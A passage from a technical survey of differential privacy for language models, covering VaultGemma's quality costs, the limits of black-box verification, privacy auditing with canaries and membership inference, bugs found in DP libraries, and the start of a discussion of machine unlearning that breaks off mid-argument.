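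The choice of record, or privacy unit, therefore matters as much as ε. If someone has written 500 emails, protecting each email with ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 500 for the writer. User-level privacy avoids this by treating everything from one person as a single record, and Sinha and McKenna recommend it where the data clearly map to users. Web pages seldom map clearly to users, so VaultGemma's unit is the sequence. User-level privacy protects the people who supply the data, but not everyone mentioned in it. If 40 colleagues write emails about Ada's illness, that information is spread over 40 other people's records.

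Developers must also define what it means for two datasets to differ in one record. Abadi and colleagues compare datasets with and without a given example, whereas VaultGemma's accounting is based on replacing a sequence with a blank. Swapping one person's record for another's is a removal plus an addition, so an algorithm with ε = 2 for removing or adding a record may have ε = 4 for swaps.

### The cost in quality

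The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on ARC-E (easy science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
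| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The gap with Gemma 3 is largest in general knowledge, where VaultGemma correctly answers fewer than a third as many questions. On HellaSwag, it scores well below even GPT-2. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. Training the same model without clipping and noise would better isolate the effect of differential privacy.

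Private training also seems to make the text a model generates less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text from the same three models. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, it averaged 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2.

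### Private training in 2026

No developer appears to have announced a larger language model trained privately from scratch since VaultGemma. Much of the work in 2026 has instead used private fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on public data and train it further on sensitive data with DP-SGD. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented a way for companies to do this with Gemma models, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applied it to a code-completion model.

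The choice of public data affects how well the model predicts text. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) tested a method for choosing the mix of public text before fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter model on emails from employees of the energy company Enron. With user-level privacy and ε = 1, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% compared with an even mix.

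Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private training from scratch, but its privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that the original model may already have memorised personal information from the web, which private fine-tuning does not erase, so calling the result "private" can create false confidence.

Google also trains small models privately for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with the device as the privacy unit. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted data that only published programs can process, inside secure hardware, so outsiders can inspect how those programs protect privacy. Training uses an algorithm related to DP-SGD whose required noise depends on how often each phone contributes and how far apart its contributions are. Under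 the old system, phones took part when they were available, and one phone could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds. The new system collects the data first and can spread it evenly, so each phone contributes at most three times. This cut the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

Daly and colleagues compared a model from the new system with the English model already in use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The privacy loss fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on a related scale called zCDP, which a standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ translates to ε of about 8.3 and 4.7. The new ε is higher than VaultGemma's 2.0, but it covers everything a phone contributed, whereas VaultGemma's covers one passage of text. The keyboard models have at most 10 million parameters,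 a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Both groups used privately trained models, so the result does not show how much better a model trained without differential privacy would have been.

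## The limits of verifying differential privacy from outside

Google publishes the programs that process Gboard's data, but many companies keep their privacy software secret. When Gilbert and McMillan wrote in 2018, Apple had released a white paper and a patent that left open many questions about its implementation. They asked how much an outsider could establish about a secret algorithm by running it and looking at its outputs. They assumed the outsider could run the algorithm on any dataset as often as needed, although each run is a full training run if the algorithm trains a model.

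### What a privacy tester has to do

In their definition, a tester runs the algorithm a fixed number of times and then accepts or rejects the owner's claim. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is true, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the algorithm is "α-far" from meeting it. For pure differential privacy, α is a margin in ε. If the owner claims ε = 1 and α is 0.5, the tester must accept algorithms whose true ε is at most 1 and reject those above 1.5. It may accept or reject those in between. For approximate privacy, which allows a positive δ, ε stays fixed and α is a margin in δ.

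Repeating the whole test 101 times and taking the majority verdict reduces a one-in-three chance of error to less than one in a thousand.

### Verifying privacy is as hard as breaking it

Breaking privacy here means telling two neighbouring datasets apart. Two datasets are r-distinguishable if someone who knows the algorithm and sees r outputs, all from the same dataset, can name that dataset with probability at least 2/3, whichever of the two it is. Gilbert and McMillan prove that if a tester works with r runs per dataset, every algorithm it must reject has a pair of r-distinguishable neighbouring datasets.

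The proof uses the tester to build an attack. Suppose a hospital's training algorithm is far from private. Its ε or δ is the worst value over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so some pair shows the full violation. Let that pair be the hospital's files with and without Ada's. An attacker holds r models and wants to know whether the hospital trained them with Ada's file. She knows the algorithm, so she trains r more models, all with Ada's file. She then gives both groups of models to the tester, as if they came from an algorithm that accepts only two datasets and each group came from a different one.

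If the hospital used Ada's file, both piles come from the same distribution. The imaginary algorithm then ignores its input, which makes it perfectly private, so the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the hospital left her file out, the piles come from the pair that shows the violation, and the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3. The attacker can therefore take "accept" to mean that Ada's file was used and "reject" to mean that it was left out, using only r of the hospital's models.

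The algorithm that reveals its dataset's identifier with probability δ, and otherwise outputs 0, shows how large r can be. Suppose the owner claims that δ is 10⁻⁹ when it is really 10⁻⁸. An attacker learns nothing from a 0, so she needs at least a one-in-three chance of seeing an identifier to name the right dataset two times in three. With the true δ, that takes about 0.4/δ runs, or 40 million. A tester that reliably rejects this algorithm therefore needs at least 40 million runs on each dataset.

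A successful test also reveals something about the data it used. Liu and Oh (2019) therefore conclude in *Minimax Rates of Estimating Approximate Differential Privacy* that testers should not use sensitive records.

### How many runs a tester needs

Gilbert and McMillan also calculate limits for particular kinds of claim. In the table below, n is the number of different outputs the algorithm can produce, and β is the smallest probability it gives to any output on any dataset. The entries are numbers of runs per dataset, ignoring constant factors.

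| Claim | Tester sees only outputs | Tester also has an untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
| Pure privacy (δ = 0) | No finite number is enough | At least 1/(βα²); (ln n)/(α²β²) is enough |
| Approximate privacy (δ > 0) | At least roughly n or 1/α², whichever is larger; n/α² is enough | √n/α² is enough |

Pure differential privacy is impossible to verify from outputs because it limits the ratio between two probabilities, however small they are. Suppose two algorithms almost always print a dot and very occasionally print a star. With Ada's file in the data, both print a star about 1.9 times in a billion runs. Without her file, one prints a star about 2.1 times in a billion, which gives ε = 0.1, and the other only about four times in a billion billion, which gives ε = 19.9. A tester would probably need hundreds of millions of runs to see one star. However many runs the tester does, a worse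 algorithm with rarer stars could still pass.

A positive δ makes testing possible, because the claim then tolerates sufficiently rare violations. But the tester must still measure common outputs very precisely. Suppose an algorithm prints heads or tails, with heads 50% of the time on one dataset. The privacy limit applies to tails as well as heads, so with ε = 0.1 the algorithm may print heads on a neighbouring dataset with probability up to about 0.5476 + 0.9δ. The tester must distinguish an algorithm at this limit from one whose δ is larger by α, and whose probability of heads may be only about 0.9α higher. The proportion of heads in r runs varies by about 0.5/√r by chance, so the tester needs about 1/α² runs to detect the difference.

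Detecting errors as small as δ requires α to be about the size of δ, which takes about 1/δ² runs. Gilbert and McMillan suggest thinking of δ as about 10⁻⁸, which means 10¹⁶ runs per dataset. Even if each training run took one second and a million ran in parallel, this would take more than 300 years. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would require nearly 10²⁰ runs.

Cruder leaks are easier to find. About 10⁸ runs would probably expose the algorithm that prints identifiers, because a single printed identifier proves the leak. The figure of 10¹⁶ applies to a tester that must reliably detect every way of exceeding the limit.

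The other term, n, is the number of possible outputs, which is far too large for trained models. A model with a billion 16-bit weights is one of 2^(16 billion) possible outputs. A tester can reduce n to two by recording only whether each model gets Ada's diagnosis right. By the post-processing property, if these yes-or-no results violate differential privacy, so does the training algorithm. But even if the results look private, the models may still reveal Ada's file in some other way.

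Later work strengthened the impossibility result. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the algorithm, no method can guarantee an estimate of ε to any chosen precision and confidence. This holds even if the number of samples can be adjusted during testing, and even if the method only has to disprove privacy. Some violations are easy to find, but no method is guaranteed to find them all. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest developer can hide a leak that no feasible amount of black-box testing will reveal.

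### What a description of the algorithm adds

An owner can make testing easier by describing the algorithm. In the most generous case Gilbert and McMillan consider, the owner supplies the exact distribution of outputs for every dataset, but the tester does not trust it. The tester calculates whether the described algorithm would be private, then runs the real one to check whether its outputs match the description. Checking a match takes fewer samples than estimating an unknown distribution. With n possible outputs, the number of samples grows roughly with √n rather than n, and for a million outputs √n is a thousandth of n. But this method still needs at least 1/α² runs, so δ = 10⁻⁸ remains untestable in practice.

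For pure privacy, the description turns an impossible task into a finite one if no output is too rare. In the coin-flip survey, the rarer answer has probability β = 1/4, so with α = 0.1 the bound in the table is about 1,100 answers, ignoring constants. If some output has probability one in a billion, the tester needs at least about 10¹¹ runs for the same margin. If an output can have probability zero, the description gives no improvement.

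Gilbert and McMillan prove that a tester who knows only the average output for each dataset generally cannot verify pure differential privacy. So if the tester does not know how the noise behaves, it is not enough for the owner to disclose which statistic the algorithm is meant to compute.

### Testing a weaker promise

All these figures are for a single dataset, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbours. "Random" differential privacy asks for less. It draws a dataset at random from some population, replaces one record with another random draw, and requires the privacy limit to hold with probability at least 1 − γ. Gilbert and McMillan find that a tester with no description can work efficiently only if the promise tolerates both unlikely outputs and unlikely datasets. The number of runs is then roughly

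4n(1 + e^(2ε)) · ln(1/γ) / (γδ²).

For an algorithm with two possible outputs, ε = 0.1, and δ and γ both at 1%, this comes to about 80 million. That is a lot of work to verify a weak guarantee that leaves out 1% of datasets. That 1% could easily include datasets containing patients with very rare diseases, who may be the most at risk of leaving a trace in a model.

### Estimates for a chosen pair of datasets

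Testing is easier when the tester chooses two neighbouring datasets and asks only how well the algorithm hides the difference between them. Liu and Oh estimate δ for such a pair at a given ε. The simplest method counts how often each output appears with each dataset and puts these frequencies into the definition of δ. Its mean squared error is at worst about e^ε · n/r, where n is the number of possible outputs and r is the number of samples. With 100 possible outputs, ε = 0.1 and a million samples, the typical error is about 0.01. That is accurate enough to catch an algorithm that leaks one time in ten, but a million times too coarse for δ = 10⁻⁸. When there are about as many possible outputs as samples, a more sophisticated method is as accurate with a million samples as the simple one is with 14 million. Liu and Oh prove that no method can do substantially better.

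They used their estimator to identify algorithms with incorrect privacy claims. Several published variants of the "sparse vector technique" have this problem. The original technique reports which of a series of counts exceed a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold and to each count, and stops after reporting a set number of counts above the threshold. One faulty variant adds no noise to the counts, and another has no limit on how many it reports. The variants' designers had published incorrect privacy proofs.

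For pure privacy, *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (Askin, Kutta and Dette, 2021) estimates ε for a chosen pair of neighbouring datasets without knowledge of how the algorithm works, assuming that the probabilities of its outputs vary smoothly. The true ε is the largest value over all pairs, so the estimate for any one pair can only provide a lower bound, and the method's confidence interval has no upper end.

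Gorla and colleagues go further under stronger assumptions. They study noise that people add to their own answers, as in the coin-flip survey, but with a continuous range of outputs. They assume a limit on how steeply the probability density can rise or fall, strict enough that the density cannot reach zero anywhere in the range. This rules out the vanishingly rare outputs behind the impossibility proof. If the density also changes smoothly with a person's true answer, testing a grid of answers is enough to estimate ε for all of them. In an experiment with a common type of noise, they needed about 400 times fewer samples than their theory required. A company can still make the estimator confirm a false ε by lying about how smooth its algorithm is. Gorla and colleagues add a check for such lies, but it works poorly when the true steepness is close to what the company claims.

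A newer method, from Askin, Dette and colleagues' *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025), estimates an attacker's whole trade-off between false alarms and misses, typically in one or two minutes on a personal computer. Under a guarantee of ε = 0.1 with negligible δ, for example, an attacker who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms must miss at least 94% of real cases. The method chooses its pair of datasets by simple rules of thumb, so it may overlook a pair that leaks more. Practical audits of model training also work with chosen records, and they try to get useful lower bounds on privacy loss from far fewer training runs.

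### Proofs about source code

Anyone with the source code can try to prove that the program is private instead of sampling its outputs. Such a proof, like the short calculation for the coin-flip survey, covers every pair of datasets and every output, including outputs too rare to appear in 10¹⁶ runs.

Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2019) prove in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is differentially private, even when programs are limited to one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output. They also identify a restricted class of programs that a computer can always check. In these programs, random numbers may determine which branch the program takes but may not appear in its output. For each such program, their tool either proves privacy for every ε or returns an exact counterexample. The tool handled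 both correct and faulty versions of the sparse vector technique.

Even when a checker exists, it may be too slow. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi and Nissim, 2019) shows that even approximating the privacy level of a program without loops is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023), allowing loops makes the problem significantly harder, although it remains decidable if the program handles only finite data. These results concern arbitrary programs, so developers can avoid the difficulty by designing a program whose privacy can be proved, as Abadi and colleagues did with DP-SGD.

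People make mistakes in such proofs, as they did with the sparse vector variants, so some researchers write their proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Sato and Minamide did this for algorithms that use continuous noise in *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024). *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) extends this kind of work to Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits a kind of average privacy loss instead of the worst case.

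A proof about ideal noise may not apply to the noise a computer generates. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, so some noisy results may be possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a system that avoids this problem by using exact whole-number arithmetic. SampCert includes more than 12,000 lines of machine-checked proof in the language Lean, covering the theory of differential privacy and the code that generates the noise. Amazon Web Services uses the noise generators in its products.

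SampCert still relies on some unproved parts. One way of running it adds 57 lines of C++ and takes random bytes from the operating system, and the proofs do not cover either. Amazon instead translates the generators into Python through another language, so its users have to trust the translation. Amazon has not deployed the verified code that answers database queries, partly because it would be harder to fit into existing software. The proofs also do not rule out leaks through a program's running time.

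Sato and Minamide note that small changes to a program can break its privacy, so a proof for one version may not hold for the next. Audits that use partial access to code have the same limit, so *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) records the exact version of each library it audited.

A proof about published code also does not show that the company ran that code on its customers' data. Cryptographic proofs of training can address this, and for one class of simpler models, Bell and colleagues have made checking such a proof take less computation than the training itself.

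## Privacy auditing and its one-sided evidence

A proof covers the algorithm as written, but the program that trains the model may differ from it. A privacy auditor checks the program by trying to tell from a trained model whether a particular record was in its training data. If she succeeds more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. Since no finite amount of testing can determine the true ε in general, she seeks only a lower bound on it.

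### How an audit works

Suppose a hospital claims that its training algorithm is differentially private and lets an auditor run it. She chooses a dataset and an extra record, called a canary. Unusual canaries, such as a mislabelled image, tend to leave clearer traces than typical records. She trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, using fresh random noise each time.

Next she runs a membership inference attack, in which she guesses for each model whether the canary was in its training data. In a simple attack, she measures how well the model predicts the canary, because models usually fit their training records better than other records. She guesses "in" if this score is above some threshold and "out" otherwise. The false positive rate α is the fraction of models trained without the canary for which she guesses "in", and the false negative rate β is the fraction of models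 trained with the canary for which she guesses "out".

Differential privacy prevents both rates from being very low. Let S be the set of models for which the attack guesses "in". Training produces a model in S with probability 1 − β if the canary is in the data and α if it is not, so the definition requires

1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

Rearranging gives ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − β)/α). The same argument for the models classified as "out" gives a second inequality with α and β swapped. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, compare the training algorithm to a noisy channel that carries one bit, "in" or "out". If an attacker can read the bit reliably, the channel is less noisy than its owner promised.

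The auditor has counted errors in a limited number of runs, so she does not know the true rates. She replaces them with upper confidence limits, ᾱ and β̄, usually calculated by the Clopper-Pearson method. This takes the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a 2.5% chance of happening. Each limit then holds with 97.5% confidence, and both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The audit reports

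ε_L = max{ ln((1 − δ − β̄)/ᾱ), ln((1 − δ − ᾱ)/β̄), 0 }.

Suppose the attack makes 50 false positives and 600 false negatives in the 2,000 runs. The observed rates are 5% and 60%, and the upper limits are about 6.5% and 63.1%. With δ = 0, the bound is ln(0.369/0.065), or about 1.7. This refutes a claim of ε = 1 but not ε = 2. The observed rates would have given ln 8, or about 2.1.

### What a perfect attack can certify

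Now suppose the algorithm simply publishes its training data, so its true ε is infinite. The attack makes no mistakes in 2,000 runs. The upper limit p on each error rate satisfies (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0037. This is the rule of three again, with 3.7 in place of 3 because the confidence level is higher. The bound is

ln(0.9963/0.0037) ≈ 5.6.

If the hospital had claimed ε = 8, these results would not contradict it. Anyone who looked at the output would see patient files, but the error counts alone cannot distinguish this algorithm from one with an ε of 6. The number of error-free runs needed grows in proportion to e^ε. Certifying that ε is at least 8 takes about 11,000 runs on each side, and certifying at least 10 takes about 81,000.

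Auditors can get much higher bounds from the same runs by assuming that the algorithm hides records the way Gaussian noise does. Dorseuil and colleagues describe this as the preferred method for DP-SGD. Auditors calculate how far apart two bell curves would have to be to produce the observed error rates, then convert that distance into ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, 2,000 perfect guesses would give a bound of about 36 instead of 5.6.

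The Gaussian conversion gives a stronger result because it assumes that some rare outputs are far more revealing than the typical one, as they are with Gaussian noise. The coin-flip survey has only two possible outputs, and neither is more revealing than the other. An attacker who guesses each person's true answer from their form is wrong 25% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. From these error rates, the general formula gives ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, which is exactly the survey's ε, while the Gaussian conversion would give about 6.2.

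### What a weak attack shows

Suppose instead that the program copies every patient's file into the last decimal places of the model's weights, where the data has almost no effect on predictions. The true ε is again infinite. An attack that looks only at predictions will be right about half the time, and the audit will report a bound of 0.

The result of a privacy audit can depend heavily on the attack used. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, audited image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, using only the finished models. The usual attack ranks canaries by their raw scores. Their alternative predicts the score each image would get if the model had never seen it, and compares the actual score with that prediction. In one setting with 20,000 training images, this raised the average bound from 0.055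 to 0.146 with the same training algorithm. Across all their settings, the average bounds ranged from 0.055 to 0.503.

An audit's result also depends on the choice of canary. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, attacked image classifiers trained without differential privacy. When the canaries were ordinary images, the attack detected 5% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, which is no better than guessing. It detected 22% of mislabelled images and 31% of images optimised to be detectable. An auditor who used only ordinary images would have found no leak in a training procedure that has no privacy guarantee.

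If the bound is higher than the claimed ε, the auditor can conclude that the claim is false, because a correct algorithm would produce such a result at most 5% of the time. One invented dataset is enough, since the claim covers every dataset. The auditor can't tell from the violation whether the mistake is in the proof or the program, or whether any real patient's record has leaked.

A lower bound that falls below the claimed ε rules out only values smaller than the bound. If the hospital claims 8 and the audit gives a lower bound of 0.5, the true value could be 0.5, 8 or 800. If the audit gives 7.5, the hospital also learns that its proven limit of 8 is nearly tight, because no better analysis could bring it below 7.5. But only the proof provides evidence that ε is no higher than 8.

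### Auditing in one run

Training thousands of large models is too expensive. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced a method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, she guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

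If the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if the attacker knows about all the other canaries. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is therefore no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads from the same number of flips of a coin with that bias. The audit's lower bound is the largest ε for which at least as many correct guesses as were observed would have at most a 5% chance. With 90 correct guesses out of 100, the bound is about 1.6. With 1,000 out of 1,000, it is about 5.8, slightly higher than the bound from 2,000 separate training runs with a perfect attack.

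The method gives a valid lower bound, but for some algorithms the bound stays low however many canaries the auditor uses. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate this with three algorithms whose true ε is infinite:

- "Name and Shame" publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns about one canary and has to guess about the others, so her accuracy approaches 50% as the number of guesses grows.
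- "All or Nothing" publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. With a single run, the auditor will probably see nothing, and her expected accuracy is only 50% plus p/2.
- The XOR algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry except Ada's can work out hers, but an auditor who has randomised all the entries knows none of them and can only guess.

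Keinan and colleagues use the term "interference" for the problem with XOR. The machine that prints the average of ten ages has the same problem, since an auditor who knows none of the ages learns very little about any one of them from the average. Auditing with many runs avoids interference by changing one record and keeping the others fixed. With the right pair of datasets and the best attack, the lower bound from this method approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows.

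In a neural network, two similar canaries can interfere because training on one also changes the model's score on the other. An auditor with enough access can largely prevent this by inserting artificial gradients directly into training, each affecting a different weight. Keinan and colleagues found that having several canaries share a weight can still be worthwhile, because it allows more canaries. When they audited DP-SGD with ε = 2, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight. Beyond a certain number, interference outweighed the benefit.

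Auditors who can insert only ordinary training examples, called canaries, have to design them carefully. Dagréou and colleagues look for canaries that strongly affect their own scores but not each other's. Their method produced a set of images in 1.2 hours, compared with 96 to 120 hours for an earlier method. They report that one-run audits of finished models are still weaker than audits with many runs.

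Other improvements get tighter bounds from the same guesses. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri replaced the single pair (ε, δ) with the algorithm's whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, also account for how the auditor picks her most confident guesses. The most confident guess out of a huge number should almost always be right, even for a fairly private algorithm, so its being right is weaker evidence of a leak than a correct guess about a typical canary. In simulations with simple Gaussian noise and enough canaries, their bound came close to the true ε, which neither earlier method achieved. Their method also gave higher bounds than both for DP-SGD.

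In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) score each canary by adding up the trace it leaves over the whole of training. They fit one bell curve to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded ones, then calculate ε from the two curves without turning the scores into yes-or-no guesses. They tested this on a correct version of DP-SGD with ε = 8 and on three versions with deliberate mistakes that were still labelled ε = 8. The last three columns give each method's lower bound.

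| Program | True ε | Steinke | Mahloujifar | Agrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as claimed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the claimed sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Steinke's method missed all three mistakes, including one that nearly tripled ε. Mahloujifar's caught two, and Agrawal and colleagues' caught all three. Their auditor inserted 5,000 artificial gradients, called canaries, and had access to every noisy update during training. The bound also depends on the scores following bell curves and on real training examples adding nothing to the weights that carry the canaries. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that these assumptions failed in their experiments, but a different bug might break them.

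### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

An audit can show that a claim is false only if its bound is statistically valid, and many published bounds were not. The Clopper-Pearson limits hold for a threshold fixed in advance, but many auditors tried a range of thresholds on the same scores and reported the highest bound. With enough thresholds, some will look better than they are by chance. Auditors who use a single run make the same mistake when they try different numbers of guesses and report the best result, as Liu and colleagues did, so even their small bounds may be too high.

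Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect in October 2026 by simulating Gaussian noise with a known level of privacy. In the worst case, 19.4% of audits reported a bound above the true value, almost four times the 5% that the audits' confidence level allows. Collecting more data did not lower the error rate, which was below 5% with 100 samples on each side and highest with 10,000. A regulator who relied on such audits could wrongly judge up to one in five correct programs to be faulty.

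An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on one part of the scores and calculating the bound on the rest. In the version that Dorseuil and colleagues recommend as a default, the auditor divides the scores into five parts, uses each part in turn to choose a threshold, calculates a bound from the other four at a stricter confidence level, and reports the highest of the five bounds. The auditor must also choose a method before seeing the scores, because picking the best of several valid methods afterwards brings the bias back.

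They then reran earlier audits and recalculated the bounds. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions for four of these audits, and the "valid" columns show results from the best valid method. Jagielski and colleagues' 2020 audit used many training runs but had access only to the finished models. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audit used many runs and had access to the updates during training. The other two audits each used one run and also had access to the updates.

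| Audit | Claimed ε = 1, original | Claimed ε = 1, valid | Claimed ε = 8, original | Claimed ε = 8, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr | 0.54 | 0.04 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke | 0.55 | 0.36 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Mahloujifar | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5.18 | 4.4 |

Jagielski and colleagues had chosen their threshold on separate data, so their original bounds were valid, and a more efficient method raised them. For the audits that had the bias, the valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower, with the largest drop in Nasr and colleagues' audit at ε = 1. The bias explains only part of the difference, because the valid methods are very cautious. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value less than 0.5% of the time, although 5% would have been acceptable. Better methods could raise the valid bounds somewhat.

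### Bugs in privacy libraries

Reading and instrumenting the code can reveal mistakes that statistical attacks would struggle to find. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* reports finding 13 privacy violations in a test of 12 open-source libraries. The method runs a program on one dataset and records the random output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and forces those steps to repeat the recorded outputs. Only the inputs to the noise steps should differ between the runs, and by no more than the program declares. Any other difference means that private data has influenced something it should not have.

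Suppose a program doubles a count of patients and then adds only enough noise to hide a change of one. One extra patient changes the input to the noise step by two, so comparing that input across a single pair of runs exposes the mistake. A statistical audit would have to detect the shortfall in noise from many random outputs.

Several of the bugs were of this kind. In SmartNoise SDK, a function limited extreme values but then calculated its result from the original data, so one outlier could have an unlimited effect. A data-synthesis program in the Private-PGM package underestimated the most that one record could change a score, which is 4. The original research code had the correct figure, and the mistake seems to have appeared when developers moved the code into the package. In Synthcity, certain settings reduced the noise to zero. MOSTLY AI's software ran two noisy calculations on the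 same column but counted the privacy loss from only one.

Other programs used private data to make decisions that they treated as public. Diffprivlib's logistic regression took its list of possible categories from the records, so one patient with a rare diagnosis could add a category to the model. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records to set its batch size. That number is private if the guarantee is meant to hide whether someone took part. The paper notes that the effect shrinks as datasets grow, and that someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. One accounting bug, in SmartNoise SQL, leaked nothing because it made the program overstate its privacy loss.

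The testers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the count of 13 is not a full inventory. They found no bugs in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP that they tested. But a clean result covers only the datasets and program paths they tried, so it can't prove that a library is correct. The paper recommends that developers use vetted frameworks that track sensitivity automatically, such as OpenDP or Tumult Analytics, where possible. In its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees (Special Publication 800-226, 2025), the US standards agency NIST also warns of "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting differential privacy into practice.

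### How much a clean audit is worth

A clean audit can still count in a program's favour if the audit would probably have caught a serious mistake. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the bounds were between 72% and 86% of the true ε, so with a claimed ε of 8, their method would start to detect violations at a true value of roughly 10. A clean result is therefore good evidence against mistakes like the three they planted, which raised ε to 12 or more, but little evidence against a mistake that raised ε from 8 to 9. Steinke's method reported only 5.5 when the true value was 22, so a clean result from it would be much less reassuring.

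An auditor who sees only finished models can still run a strong test if she controls enough of the set-up. Annamalai and De Cristofaro started training from weights chosen to make the canary as easy to detect as possible. When Dorseuil and colleagues reran this audit with a claimed ε of 10, a valid method gave a bound of 8.06. This suggests that low bounds from other audits of finished models often reflect weak attacks or easier conditions, and that keeping the training steps secret provides little protection in the worst case.

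These tests need the developer's cooperation, because someone who can only query a finished model cannot randomly choose which canaries its training data included. Dorseuil and colleagues mention newer "zero-run" audits that compare training records with records not used in training. The auditor then needs to know which records the developer used, and to correct for any other differences between the two groups. If the training records are older, for example, an attack may tell the groups apart by age, and the auditor may mistake this for a trace of training.

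## Machine unlearning and other claims about how a model was made

An auditor who has only the finished model has to rely on the developer to say which records it was trained on. This matters when someone withdraws their data. Suppose Ada lets a hospital train a model on her file and later asks the hospital to delete the file, as European data protection law allows. Machine unlearning is the task of changing the model so that it no longer depends on her file.

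### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest method is to discard the model and train a new one without Ada's file. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls this exact unlearning. Retraining for every request is expensive, so some developers use a method called SISA, which splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines their predictions. With 20 equal parts, deleting Ada's file means retraining only one of the 20 models, at about a twentieth of the cost.

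Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. In one method, the developer records how much each batch changed the weights and later subtracts the changes from batches that included Ada's file. Some of the file's influence remains, because every later update was computed from weights the file had shifted.

Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset, x the deleted record and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

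Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S].

The strictest approximate methods allow these probabilities to differ by up to a factor of e^ε plus a small δ, as in differential privacy. If the hospital trained its model with a differentially private algorithm, it can therefore meet this standard for one deletion without changing the model. The guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate, as with group privacy.

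Other researchers have used a looser definition, under which a model has unlearned a record if its weights are close to those of a model trained without that record. Thudi and colleagues directed their main argument against this definition.

### The argument from identical weights

The argument runs as follows:

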